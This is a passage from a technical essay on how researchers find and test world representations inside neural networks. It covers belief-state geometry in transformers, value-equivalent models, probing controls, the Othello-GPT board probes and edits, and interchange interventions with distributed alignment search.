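where $\lambda$ is the first group's share of their combined probability and $h(\lambda)$ is the entropy of that split. For two equally likely docks, $h(\lambda)$ is 1 bit and the average divergence is 0.1 bits. The distinction therefore survives as long as $\beta$ is below 0.1.

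Now suppose the log is unreliable and records the correct dock only 60 percent of the time, and the other dock otherwise. The divergence in those contexts drops from 1 bit to about 0.03. The distinction now disappears once $\beta$ passes 0.003, although the docks themselves haven't changed.

This matters for facts that people care about but that have little effect on the next word. Dalla Riva's examples include whether mathematics is valid and whether code is correct. A model under pressure to be simple could drop these facts and keep fine details of spelling. Later training that scores correctness directly can make such facts worth keeping. However, Dalla Riva added the penalty $\beta$ himself, and he does not claim that gradient descent follows it.

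### Tracking probabilities instead of states

So far the encoding has had direct access to the state of the world. A language model has only the text so far, which often leaves several states possible. The best it can do is assign each one the right probability.

A hidden Markov model is a simple mathematical version of this situation. A process moves between hidden states according to fixed probabilities and produces a token at each step. An observer sees only the tokens. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a process that produces 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeats. Its hidden state is its place in the cycle. The observer's belief state is the probability of each hidden state, given the tokens so far.

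| Digits so far | Fixed 0 is next | Fixed 1 is next | Random digit is next | Chance that the next digit is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

Each belief follows from the one before by Bayes' rule. If $\eta$ is the current list of probabilities and the observer sees token $x$, the new list is

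$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}.$$

For each current state, the matrix $T^{(x)}$ contains the probability of producing $x$ and moving to each next state. The denominator rescales the results so that they add up to one.

Three rows of the table give the same prediction for the next digit but different predictions for the digits after it. After 01, the observer can be sure that the next three digits will be a random digit, then a 0, then a 1. After 10, two places in the cycle are still possible. An observer who remembered only that the chances were even for the next digit would predict less accurately a step or two later. A transformer, however, can reread the whole text at every step, so in principle it could work out the difference when it needed it. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether transformers represent full belief states.

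Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on such processes and fitted a linear map from activations to the correct beliefs. The activations came from the residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. One process, Mess3, has three hidden states. Its belief states form a fractal when plotted inside a triangle whose corners represent certainty about each state. The linear map recovered this fractal from a residual stream of 64 numbers. When the researchers shuffled which belief belonged to which activation, the pattern collapsed.

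The fractal in Mess3 doesn't show whether the model represents beliefs or only next-token probabilities. Each is a linear function of the other, so a linear probe that finds one will also find the other. A second process gives better evidence because many of its 36 belief states give the same next-token prediction. It produces two random bits followed by a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The distances between the represented beliefs closely matched the distances between the true beliefs ($R^2$ = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), but matched the differences in next-token predictions much less well ($R^2$ = 0.31). Shai and colleagues found this arrangement only when they combined the activations of all layers. The final layer alone didn't contain it, which makes sense if that layer needs only the information for predicting the next token.

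Large language models may do something similar with processes that were not in their training data. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested six openly available models on sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models, most of them newly invented. Linear probes on the language models' activations recovered the beliefs about the hidden state with a peak $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99. For two of the four families of processes, the activations predicted these beliefs better than the true next-token probabilities did. When the researchers edited the activations to encode a different belief, the model's output moved towards the prediction that belief implies.

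Balcells and colleagues leave open whether the information beyond what a model needs to predict the next token affects any later prediction. One of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, typically predicted only about as well as a formula based on the last three to five letters, so its activations seem to contain more information than it uses in its predictions.

The evidence is weaker for ordinary text. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had a language model write 400,000 short documents while he nudged its activations in one of eight directions, arranged in a ring. At each token, the active direction stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to a neighbour. He then trained a small transformer on the documents alone. A probe of this network recovered the ideal observer's beliefs with an $R^2$ of 0.49. A control network, trained on data in which the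 direction jumped at random, reached 0.41 when tested on the same documents. Most of the first network's score therefore comes from recognising the current direction from the recent text, and only the remaining 0.08 reflects knowledge of which direction tends to come next. As expected, the gap vanished on text before the first switch, where that knowledge doesn't help.

How to score a model also depends on whether it should track the hidden state or the belief state. In Jerpelea's experiment, even an ideal observer with full knowledge of the process correctly identified the active direction only 76 percent of the time. Scored against the hidden state, the trained network was right 58 percent of the time, but more than half of its errors were unavoidable given the text. If the target is the belief state, an even split between two possibilities can be exactly right, whichever one is true.

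### How the network's design shapes its beliefs

Optimal prediction determines what information the output needs, but not how each layer should arrange it. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) studied a one-layer transformer trained on Mess3. Bayes' rule updates beliefs one token at a time, whereas attention, the part of a transformer that gathers information from earlier tokens, combines them all at once. The activations just after attention formed a fractal that matched a simpler calculation instead of the correct beliefs. This calculation starts from the long-run probabilities and adds a separate correction for each earlier token, as if it were the only token seen. The rest of the layer then turned the result into the correct beliefs. A test that compared only the activations after attention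 with the correct beliefs would therefore mistake an intermediate step for an error.

A network may also learn a more compact representation. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined five independent processes into one stream, with each token encoding the output of all five. Tracking every combination of their hidden states takes $3^5 - 1 = 242$ dimensions. Because the processes are independent, tracking each separately loses nothing and takes only 5 × 2 = 10. The networks' activations settled into about ten dimensions, even in networks with room for all 242.

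*Transformers learn factored representations* also tests processes that depend on one another, where tracking each process separately loses information. The networks still learned separate beliefs first and captured the dependencies only with continued training. If training stops early, a network could therefore treat related facts as unrelated, even though the objective penalises this. In the processes the paper uses, beliefs correspond one-to-one with next-token probabilities, so the results concern how networks arrange predictive information and can't show that they store more than the next token requires.

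A model can sometimes track processes separately even when they influence each other. In *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), a transformer learned from two processes that each responded to the other, and a linear probe recovered its beliefs about both with an $R^2$ of at least 0.992. The separation looks less clean in models trained on ordinary text. *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models* (2026) describes separate variables whose representations overlap and share information.

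### Models trained for planning

A model that predicts every detail of its input can waste capacity on details that don't affect an agent's choices. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that different models may represent different parts of the world, depending on what is useful for prediction and decision-making. If the training score depends only on decisions, the model can drop much of the detail in its input.

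Grimm and colleagues made this precise in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020). A planner estimates how good an action is by adding the immediate reward $r$ to the value $v$ of the state $s'$ that follows, discounted by a factor $\gamma$:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,r + \gamma\, v(s')\,].$$

A model is value-equivalent to the real environment if this calculation gives the same result with either one, for every policy and every value function in some chosen set. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and a value function assigns a number to each state.

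Suppose a lift takes a robot to room A or room B with equal probability. Room A is worth 0 and room B is worth 10, so the ride is worth 5 on average. A model might predict that the lift always goes to room C, which is worth 5. The lift never goes there, but the prediction leads to the same decisions as an accurate one. It is an error if the model is supposed to track where the lift goes, but not if it is supposed to track how much the ride is worth.

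If the robot gets a second task in which A is worth 10 and the other two rooms are worth nothing, the real ride is still worth 5, but the model predicts 0. Each new value function rules out some false models. Grimm and colleagues show that if the set of policies and value functions is rich enough, only the true model remains.

The best-known system of this kind is MuZero, which DeepMind built to play Go, chess, shogi and Atari games. Its training rewards correct predictions of reward, value and which moves to consider, and does not require it to reconstruct the board or the screen. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He et al., 2023) found that MuZero's model was poor at evaluating policies unlike those it had trained on, which limits how much planning with the model can improve the agent's play.

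### Agents that can pursue many goals

If a second task can expose a false model, an agent that succeeds at a huge range of tasks should have little room for false models. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a theorem of this kind. It concerns an agent that receives a goal and then chooses actions, and it makes several assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states, and the agent sees the current state in full.
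- The agent has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other.
- The probabilities of moving between states never change.
- The agent always acts the same way given the same history and goal.
- For every goal made of up to $n$ steps in sequence, including either-or combinations, the agent succeeds at least $1 - \delta$ times as often as the best possible agent.

Let $P$ be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Richens and colleagues show that anyone who can query the agent's policy can calculate an estimate $\hat P$ with

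$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

We offer the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and see which it pursues. For example, a lever might release a ball with some unknown probability. The agent can aim for either at most three balls in ten pulls or more than three, and it has to commit with its first action. A competent agent picks the more likely outcome. We then raise the threshold to four, five and so on until the agent switches goals, and from that threshold we can estimate roughly how likely the lever is to release a ball.

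Suppose an agent does at least 90 percent as well as the best possible agent on goals of up to 101 steps. The estimate of an outcome's probability is then off by at most 0.075 if the true probability is 0.5. If the true probability is 0.01, the error can be as large as 0.015, which is more than the probability itself. The theorem therefore does not rule out a very capable agent that is wrong about rare events.

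The result depends on the requirement for several steps. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent whose goals all concern the immediate next state need not contain any model. It can be optimal even when its choices carry no information about the transition probabilities.

Few real agents would do well on every goal. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the trained agents failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee didn't apply to them. The researchers still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents became able to handle longer goals. The assumption that the agent sees everything is a more serious restriction, since most agents outside games don't. A later paper, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), argues that the conclusion holds without this assumption.

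Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove the policy contains a model, not that the agent plans with it. A table listing the right action for every history and goal would satisfy the theorem, but it would have no more of an internal model than the stored tic-tac-toe table has. The result still challenges the hope of building a general agent without learning how the world works, because the agent's behaviour would have to encode that knowledge anyway.

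Even an optimal agent of this kind may not know what causes what. If a heater and a fan always change in the same time step, the agent can predict every combination of the two without knowing whether the heater affects the fan or the fan affects the heater. It would need to know this if it also had to cope with changes to the environment itself, such as someone disconnecting the fan.

### Finding the true variables

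Two models can distinguish exactly the same states but encode them differently. Suppose the world has two independent facts, whether it is raining and whether it is Sunday. One code stores each fact separately. Another stores whether it is raining and whether the two facts match (both true or both false). Each code determines the other, so both preserve every distinction and have the same excess loss. They also have the same entropy, so they are equally simple by Dalla Riva's measure.

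A different kind of simplicity, low polynomial degree, can favour one code over the other. If we write yes as +1 and no as −1, any function of yes-or-no facts becomes a polynomial, and its degree is the largest number of facts multiplied together in one term. Predicting whether the bank is shut takes only the "Sunday" value in the first code, which is degree 1, but takes the product of both values in the second, which is degree 2. A preference for low degree therefore favours the first code if most tasks depend on rain alone or Sunday alone, but favours the second if the only task is to say whether the two facts match.

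Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025), in *When do neural networks learn world models?*, prove that a model with a bias towards low-degree solutions, trained on many tasks, recovers the variables that generated the data. This general result holds under what they call mild assumptions, even when the tasks are complicated functions of those variables. However, recovery is sensitive to the model's architecture, so a network's design can determine whether it stores "Sunday" or the stranger alternative, even if both would predict equally well.

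### What an objective fixes and what it leaves open

The objective and the training data together determine which distinctions a model must keep to avoid a higher loss, and how much the loss rises if it drops them. This is enough to reject some claims about targets before any experiment, such as the claim that next-token training on the harbour log selected a state because it tracks tin.

A trained network may not make all the distinctions that its objective rewards. There is evidence that networks trained on board games group positions by which moves are legal next, although two positions with the same legal moves can develop differently. The objective also doesn't determine how far apart a network places two states that it does distinguish. For example, Dalla Riva's theorem requires east and west to have different codes, but the codes could be nearly identical or at opposite ends of the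 network's range.

States that never occur in training also have no effect on the objective, because the formula weights each state by its probability. If rulers had appeared beside all the malignant lesions in the skin photographs and none of the benign ones, a photograph of a malignant lesion without a ruler, or a benign one with a ruler, would have had a weight of zero. Only such photographs could distinguish a model that tracks malignancy from one that tracks rulers.

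The same reasoning applies to whether training rewards a model for tracking facts or beliefs. We can describe each world state by where Paris is and where writers think it is. If texts depend only on what their writers think, then two states with the same beliefs but different facts are training-equivalent, and a model can merge them without doing worse in training. Training rewards a model for tracking the fact separately only if the data includes material that depends directly on the fact, such as the position log of a train arriving in Paris.

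## Finding a representation and showing that the model uses it

An objective can reward a network for making a distinction without the network ever learning to make it. To find out what a particular network has learned, researchers look at its activations, usually in four steps:

1. State the variable and its possible values, such as whether each square of a game board is black, white or empty.
2. Train a probe to estimate the variable from the activations, and test it on new inputs.
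3. Run the same kind of probe on controls, where a high score would have to come from something other than what the network learned.
4. Change the activations to encode a different value, and check whether the output changes as predicted.

The probe and its controls can show that the activations contain information about the variable. The intervention tests whether the network uses that information.

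### Controls for a probe

A probe is also a trained model, so it can learn things that the network never represented. Suppose a probe labels each word in a sentence with its part of speech. If the activations encode only each word's identity, the probe can memorise that "kettle" is a noun and "eat" is a verb. It would then score well even if the network had no representation of parts of speech.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorise. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so "kettle" might always count as an adverb. No network could have learned these labels, so a probe can reproduce them only by memorising each word's label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

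They tried this on ELMo, an early language model that produces a vector for each word in a sentence:

| Probe | Accuracy on real labels (%) | Accuracy on random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes do equally well on the real labels. But the one with 1,000 hidden units can memorise almost any set of labels, so its 97.3 percent accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo.

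The random labels have to stay fixed for each word. If Hewitt and Liang had drawn a new label for every occurrence, even a probe that could memorise a huge amount would have scored at chance on new sentences, and the control would not have revealed its ability to memorise.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real English but has only one label in the control, so the best strategy there is pure memorisation. Selectivity therefore measures only one shortcut, and researchers who suspect a different one need a different control.

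For example, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether transplanting an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do fairly well just by detecting how early a state came. The researchers shuffled the labels among states from the same position, which left this shortcut intact but removed any other pattern. The real probes still scored higher, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

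Researchers can also probe an untrained network, which has the same design but random weights. Random calculations preserve some information about the input, so a probe can beat chance there too, and only the trained network's improvement over that score is due to training. Finally, they can probe the raw input. If this works, the information was already easy to read before the network processed it, as with the word counts that contain a rough map of the world's cities.

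### Finding the board in Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc never leaves the board, but its colour can change many times.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer to continue lists of moves. Each move was one of 60 tokens, one for every square that is empty at the start. The network received no information about the board, colours or rules. One version was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, and another on about 110,000 championship games.

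On new games, the version trained on random games gave an illegal move as its top prediction 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent for an untrained network. To check that it wasn't just repeating memorized games, Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained another copy without any game that opened at C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate was still only 0.02 percent.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Always guessing "empty" would be wrong about 47 percent of the time. The table gives the probes' error rates, in percent, for the network trained on random games and for an untrained one.

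| Layer | Linear probe, trained network | Linear probe, untrained network | Nonlinear probe, trained network | Nonlinear probe, untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.9 | 26.7 | 11.3 | 25.5 |
| 2 | 20.5 | 27.1 | 7.5 | 25.4 |
| 3 | 20.4 | 27.6 | 4.8 | 25.5 |
| 4 | 20.6 | 28.0 | 3.4 | 25.8 |
| 5 | 21.1 | 28.3 | 2.4 | 26.0 |
| 6 | 21.6 | 28.5 | 1.8 | 26.2 |
| 7 | 22.2 | 28.7 | 1.7 | 26.2 |
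| 8 | 23.1 | 28.9 | 4.6 | 26.4 |

The nonlinear probe, with one hidden layer, does far better on the trained network than on the untrained one, while the linear probe does only slightly better. The nonlinear probe, rather than the network, may therefore have computed the board, a worry that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still mentions. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reduced the worry by showing that a linear probe works if its labels are "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white.

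### Editing the board

Suppose we want to change the disc on E6 from white to black inside the network. Li, Hopkins and colleagues let the network process a partial game up to a middle layer. They then adjusted the activations $x$ at the latest move by repeating the step

$$x' = x - \alpha \frac{\partial L}{\partial x}.$$

Here $L$ is the gap between the board the probe currently reads and the board the researchers want, and $\alpha$ is the step size. Training a probe uses the same kind of calculation to adjust the probe's weights, but here the probe stays fixed and the activations change.

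They repeated the edit at every later layer, because those layers also receive unedited information from earlier moves and can undo the change. In one example, they flipped a disc's colour at layer 5, and the probe read the original colour again at layer 6.

If the network uses this board, it should now predict the moves that are legal on the edited board. Li, Hopkins and colleagues took the network's top $N$ predictions, where $N$ is the number of legal moves on the edited board, and counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them. Across 1,000 test cases, the edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12.

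They also tried 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, and the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This is especially good evidence because an edit to an ordinary board might work by replacing the record of one legal game with the record of another, without touching any representation of the board. An edit to an impossible board can't work that way, since there is no legal game to record.

The researchers also repeated such edits square by square to map which discs a prediction depended on. In the network trained on random games, these were almost always the discs that made the move legal. In the network trained on championship games, predictions also depended on many other discs, which makes sense if it was predicting good moves.

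### Swapping values between inputs

Researchers can edit activations to values they choose, using a probe as a guide. In an interchange intervention, they instead take the new values from another run of the same network. They run the network on a base input and a source input, copy some of the source run's activations into the base run, and let the base run finish. They then compare the output with what their hypothesised algorithm would produce after the same swap.

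A burglar alarm, for example, should sound only if it is armed and the door is open. The obvious algorithm stores whether each condition holds, then checks whether both do. If the door is open in both the base and source inputs but the alarm is armed only in the source, copying the stored value for "armed" from the source run into the base run should make the alarm sound.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, describe a tiny network that computes this kind of function perfectly. If $a$ is 1 when the alarm is armed and $d$ is 1 when the door is open, its two hidden values are

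$$h_1 = 0.94a - 0.34d, \qquad h_2 = 0.34a + 0.94d,$$

and the alarm sounds if $h_1 + h_2$ is more than 1.8. One might guess that $h_1$ stores whether the alarm is armed. It is 0.60 in the source run, and $h_2$ is 0.94 in the base run. After the swap they add up to only 1.54, so the alarm stays silent and the guess is wrong.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. This network has four possible inputs and therefore 16 pairs of base and source. If we swap $h_1$ in each pair, the outputs agree in 15 cases, or 94 percent. But a network that never sounded the alarm would agree in 12, so this score needs a baseline too.

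The network stores both facts, but each is spread over both hidden values. Rotating the axes by 20 degrees gives new coordinates that are exactly $a$ and $d$. Swapping the first new coordinate and rotating back makes the alarm sound, and the results match the prediction for all 16 pairs.

In a larger network nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search, which Geiger and colleagues introduced, finds one by training:

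1. Write down an algorithm that solves the task and name the intermediate variable to look for.
2. Choose a layer and decide how many dimensions the variable may occupy.
3. Make pairs of base and source inputs, and use the algorithm to work out the correct output after each swap.
4. Rotate the activations from both runs, copy the chosen coordinates from source to base, rotate back, and let the network produce its output.
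5. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent to make these outputs match the correct ones. The network's own weights stay fixed.
6. Calculate the interchange intervention accuracy.

Geiger and colleagues tried this on a network that takes two pairs of objects as input and should output "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. They hypothesised that the network first computes whether each pair matches. With the best settings, the search scored 100 percent, while no search over groups of individual neurons scored far above 60 percent. When they instead tested for a variable representing the identity of the first object, the score was close to the chance level of 50 percent.

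They also tested a BERT language model that decides whether one sentence follows from another, for example whether a man in a taxi is in a car. The search found a variable for whether "taxi" implies "car", again with an accuracy of 100 percent. But when they searched inside this variable, it split almost perfectly into one part for each word, unlike the variable in the matching task. The network had stored the two words rather than the relation between them, so a perfect score doesn't guarantee that researchers have described the variable correctly.

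*Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extended the method to the language model Alpaca by learning how many dimensions a variable needs. Limiting the search to simple maps such as rotations matters because theoretical work suggests that a powerful enough nonlinear map could match a network to any algorithm.

### Replications and the heuristics objection

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. When trained on the full set of random games, every model predicted illegal moves less than 0.1 percent of the time. Error rates rose to between 2.8 and 6.2 percent when the models had to predict two moves in a row. Models already trained on ordinary text had no clear advantage and sometimes did worse.

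Yuan and Søgaard then fitted linear maps between the models' activations and found similarities of 69 to 97 percent, which they take as strong evidence for a shared internal board. However, the models they compared were trained on only 20,000 games, and the ones trained on random games still chose an illegal move 27 to 38 percent of the time. The similarities could partly reflect something simpler than a correct board, such as how far the game had progressed. The study shows that many kinds of model can learn to play legally, but neither their legal play nor the similarity of their activations shows whether they use an internal board.

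*MetaOthello* (2026) repeats the edits on networks trained on more than one version of the rules. Edits based on a probe for one version also worked on boards from another, even when the two probes' weights were only moderately similar. The similarity between probes' weights is therefore a poor guide to whether a network uses two representations in the same way.

The main objection to the Othello-GPT result is that the network may work out the board using many independent rules, each covering a small part of it. One rule might be that a particular disc changes colour after a particular move. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 report on an attempt to reverse-engineer the network, concludes that it probably works this way. One reader replied that, given the network's design, this could be close to the best available solution.

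The objection doesn't refute the evidence from the edits, because a network can work out the board from many local rules and still use that board to predict moves. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes such a network, which contains rule-based neurons but first updates its board and then uses it to predict moves. The objection does matter for accuracy, because a collection of local rules might fail in unusual positions that a general method would handle.

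### What makes it a world model

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg turn these tests into a definition. They divide a network at some layer, so that $f_1$ turns the input into activations and $f_2$ turns the activations into the output. The activations contain a world model if

$$g(f_1(\alpha(w))) = \varphi(w)$$

holds at least approximately for every state $w$ of the world. For Othello-GPT, $w$ is a game in progress, $\alpha$ writes down its moves, and $\varphi$ gives the current board. The readout $g$ is the probe.

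Both $g$ and $\varphi$ have to be simple. Otherwise a researcher could choose a $g$ that computes the result itself, or define $\varphi$ as whatever the activations happen to contain. Othello-GPT meets this condition with an error of 1.7 percent if a small nonlinear probe counts as simple.

Some networks would satisfy the equation trivially, so Li, Viégas and Wattenberg add two conditions. One is that the world model must be *learned*, meaning that no equally simple function can read it from the input. This excludes a surprising number of cases. Floris Takens proved that one can usually reconstruct the full state of a system with many variables from a long enough window of readings of a single quantity. A network trained on those readings might seem to have discovered the other variables when they were already recoverable from its input.

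In Othello-GPT, a linear function of the moves can tell whether a square is occupied, so a linear probe that finds the empty squares doesn't show that the model learned anything. The colours of the discs are harder to work out because they depend on the order of the moves and on which discs each move trapped. For the nonlinear probe, the fairest test would be to train the same kind of probe on the list of moves. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suggest using a random network instead when the input and the activations differ greatly in size, and Othello-GPT does well on that test.

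A world model is *emergent* only if no function as simple as the probe can read it from the output. For example, a network trained to draw the board would need to represent the board near its output. Othello-GPT produces only a score for each of 60 moves, and different boards can have the same legal moves, so the task doesn't require the output to encode the whole board. The scores could still contain more information than which moves are legal. The published probes stop at layer 8, one step before the output, so they don't quite settle whether the board can be read from the scores.

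The remaining definitions concern what the model does:

- A world model is *causal* if it determines some aspect of the output. The edits show this for Othello-GPT's board and its legal moves.
- It is *causally complete* if it determines the entire output. In Othello-GPT, any two games that led to the same board with the same player to move would then have to produce identical predictions. The edits don't establish this, and Li, Viégas and Wattenberg cite evidence that the network also uses brittle heuristics when it predicts moves.
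- It is *local* if it works only for some states of the world. Othello-GPT handles nothing except Othello, and its board can even be edited into positions that never occur in a legal game. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suspect that general-purpose systems will have only local world models.

### How these tests go wrong

**The information is present but unused.** If one half of a layer contained the board but later layers read only the other half, a probe would find the board, but editing it would not change the moves. Similarly, when Li, Hopkins and colleagues edited only the deepest layers of Othello-GPT, the probe read the new board but the network still predicted moves for the old one, because too few layers remained to act on the change.

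A model may use a representation even if editing it doesn't change the output, because later layers may restore the original value. Researchers can check for this by probing those layers after the edit.

**The probe can do the computing itself.** Signs of this are high accuracy on random labels, high accuracy on an untrained network, and accuracy that keeps rising as the probe gets larger. Accuracy did rise with probe size in Othello-GPT. This is one reason the edits matter so much, since the network, not the probe, has to produce the new moves.

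Distributed alignment search has the same weakness, because its rotation is trained to produce the right answers. Geiger and colleagues therefore tested it on untrained networks for the matching task. It couldn't raise accuracy above chance in small networks, but it could do so by exploiting random structure in networks with hidden layers far larger than the input. Anyone who uses the method on a very wide network should run this control.

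**The intervention pushes activations outside their normal range.** Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that three common methods do this. This can happen even when every copied value is normal on its own. Suppose the normal activations fill a circle of radius 1 centered at (0, 0). Combining the horizontal position of (1, 0) with the vertical position of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle.

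An internal state that no ordinary input produces can activate parts of the network that are normally inactive. In an example from Grant and colleagues, a network adds up three units and outputs "A" if the total is positive. Ordinary A inputs activate one of the first two units, and no ordinary input activates the third. When the researchers add the average difference between A and B to a B input, the total rises from 0 to 0.5 and the output changes to "A", as predicted. This appears to confirm how the network recognises A, but all of the 0.5 comes from the third unit, which the network never uses to recognise a real A.

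To detect this, researchers can measure how far the edited activations are from normal ones and compare that with how much normal ones differ from each other. They can also move the edited activations back into the normal range and see whether the effect survives. In the three-unit example, it disappears. Grant and colleagues showed that adding a penalty for abnormal activations to distributed alignment search can keep the edited activations closer to normal ones. In a synthetic test, the penalty cut their measure of the distance from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99 percent. Some departures are harmless, for example if they don't affect later layers, but researchers don't yet have a general method for telling which ones matter.

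This is a real concern for Othello-GPT, because the edits act on many layers and some create impossible boards. *MetaOthello* warns that its own edits at every layer "may over-intervene". But although a silent unit can easily flip a choice between A and B by accident, it would be much less likely to produce the correct new set of legal moves in case after case.

### From small networks to large ones

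Much of the evidence still comes from small networks. Othello-GPT has 25 million parameters, and researchers were still studying it in 2026, for example in *From States to Dynamics*, which is about detecting rule violations. The 2026 study of step-by-step reasoning used models with seven and eight billion parameters, and Alpaca has seven billion. These experiments need direct access to activations, so outside researchers can't repeat them on frontier models whose developers keep the weights private.

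Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied Leela Chess Zero, the strongest neural chess engine at the time, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They found that it represents the best moves a few turns ahead, and that in some positions its choice of move depends heavily on these representations. This suggests that internal models are not limited to toy networks. But chess has a known board and fixed rules, so researchers can say exactly what the network should represent. They can rarely do this for a model that answers questions on any subject.

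A probe is also more likely to succeed by chance in a larger model. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg point out that when a layer has enough dimensions, some linear map will probably pick out some simple fact about the world, even if the network never uses it. Controls and interventions therefore matter even more in a frontier model than in Othello-GPT.

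## Ruling out rival readings of the same representation

Researchers can find a representation, show that the network uses it, and still describe it wrongly. Li, Hopkins and colleagues needed a nonlinear probe to read the colours of Othello-GPT's discs reliably, so the network seemed to store the board in a nonlinear form. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg then got almost perfect scores from a linear probe by labelling each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), instead of by colour.

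### One board in two codes

The two sets of labels differ by whose turn it is:

| Player to move | Colour of the disc | Relative label |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | Mine |
| Black | White | Yours |
| White | Black | Yours |
| White | White | Mine |

Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate between labelling discs "black" or "white" and labelling them "mine" or "yours". But a disc that stays black for ten moves switches between "mine" and "yours" at every move.

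Let $c$ be the disc's colour and $t$ the player to move, with +1 for black and −1 for white, and let $m$ be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". Then $m = c \times t$ and $c = m \times t$. Suppose the activations store $m$ and $t$ separately. A linear probe for colour computes a weighted sum, $am + bt + k$, and classifies the disc as black if the sum is positive.

In the two rows with a black disc, $m$ and $t$ are both +1 or both −1. Both sums have to be positive, and they add up to $2k$, so $k$ must be positive. In the two rows with a white disc, both sums have to be negative, and they also add up to $2k$, so $k$ must be negative. No choice of weights can satisfy both requirements, so a linear probe can't read the colour. A nonlinear probe can, because it can multiply $m$ by $t$.

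The scores fit this explanation. At the best layer, the linear probe was 75.0 percent accurate for black and white but 99.6 percent accurate for "mine" and "yours". The nonlinear probe reached 98.7 percent for black and white. A probe that found every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would score about 75 percent.

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost the same accuracy for the relative labels and points out that they suit the task because whether a move is legal depends only on which discs are yours and which are your opponent's. If we swap the colour of every disc and the player to move, the legal moves stay the same. The two positions are training-equivalent, so the objective doesn't reward the network for representing which player is black.

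Editing experiments also support the relative code. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg changed a disc's owner by adding a single vector to the activations at each layer. This cut the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, slightly lower than with the earlier gradient-based edits. They also found parts of the network that attend only to the current player's own moves and others that attend only to the opponent's.

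It isn't always this clear which code is the natural one. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg imagine a network that calculates gravity and has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. We could call this a nonlinear representation of distance, or a linear representation of distance squared, which is the quantity in Newton's law. Someone who used a linear probe to look only for distance might miss it.

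### How a flexible map can match anything

Interventions also require researchers to choose how to translate between activations and the variables of an algorithm, so they don't remove the problem. Distributed alignment search uses a rotation for its interchange interventions, but one could instead use any invertible function, which is called an alignment map.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if researchers may use any alignment map at all, they can match any network perfectly to any algorithm, under five assumptions:

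- The possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of text are.
- Different inputs never produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activations that would produce it.
- The network is wide and deep enough to fit the algorithm's steps in order, with at least one spare coordinate in each layer.
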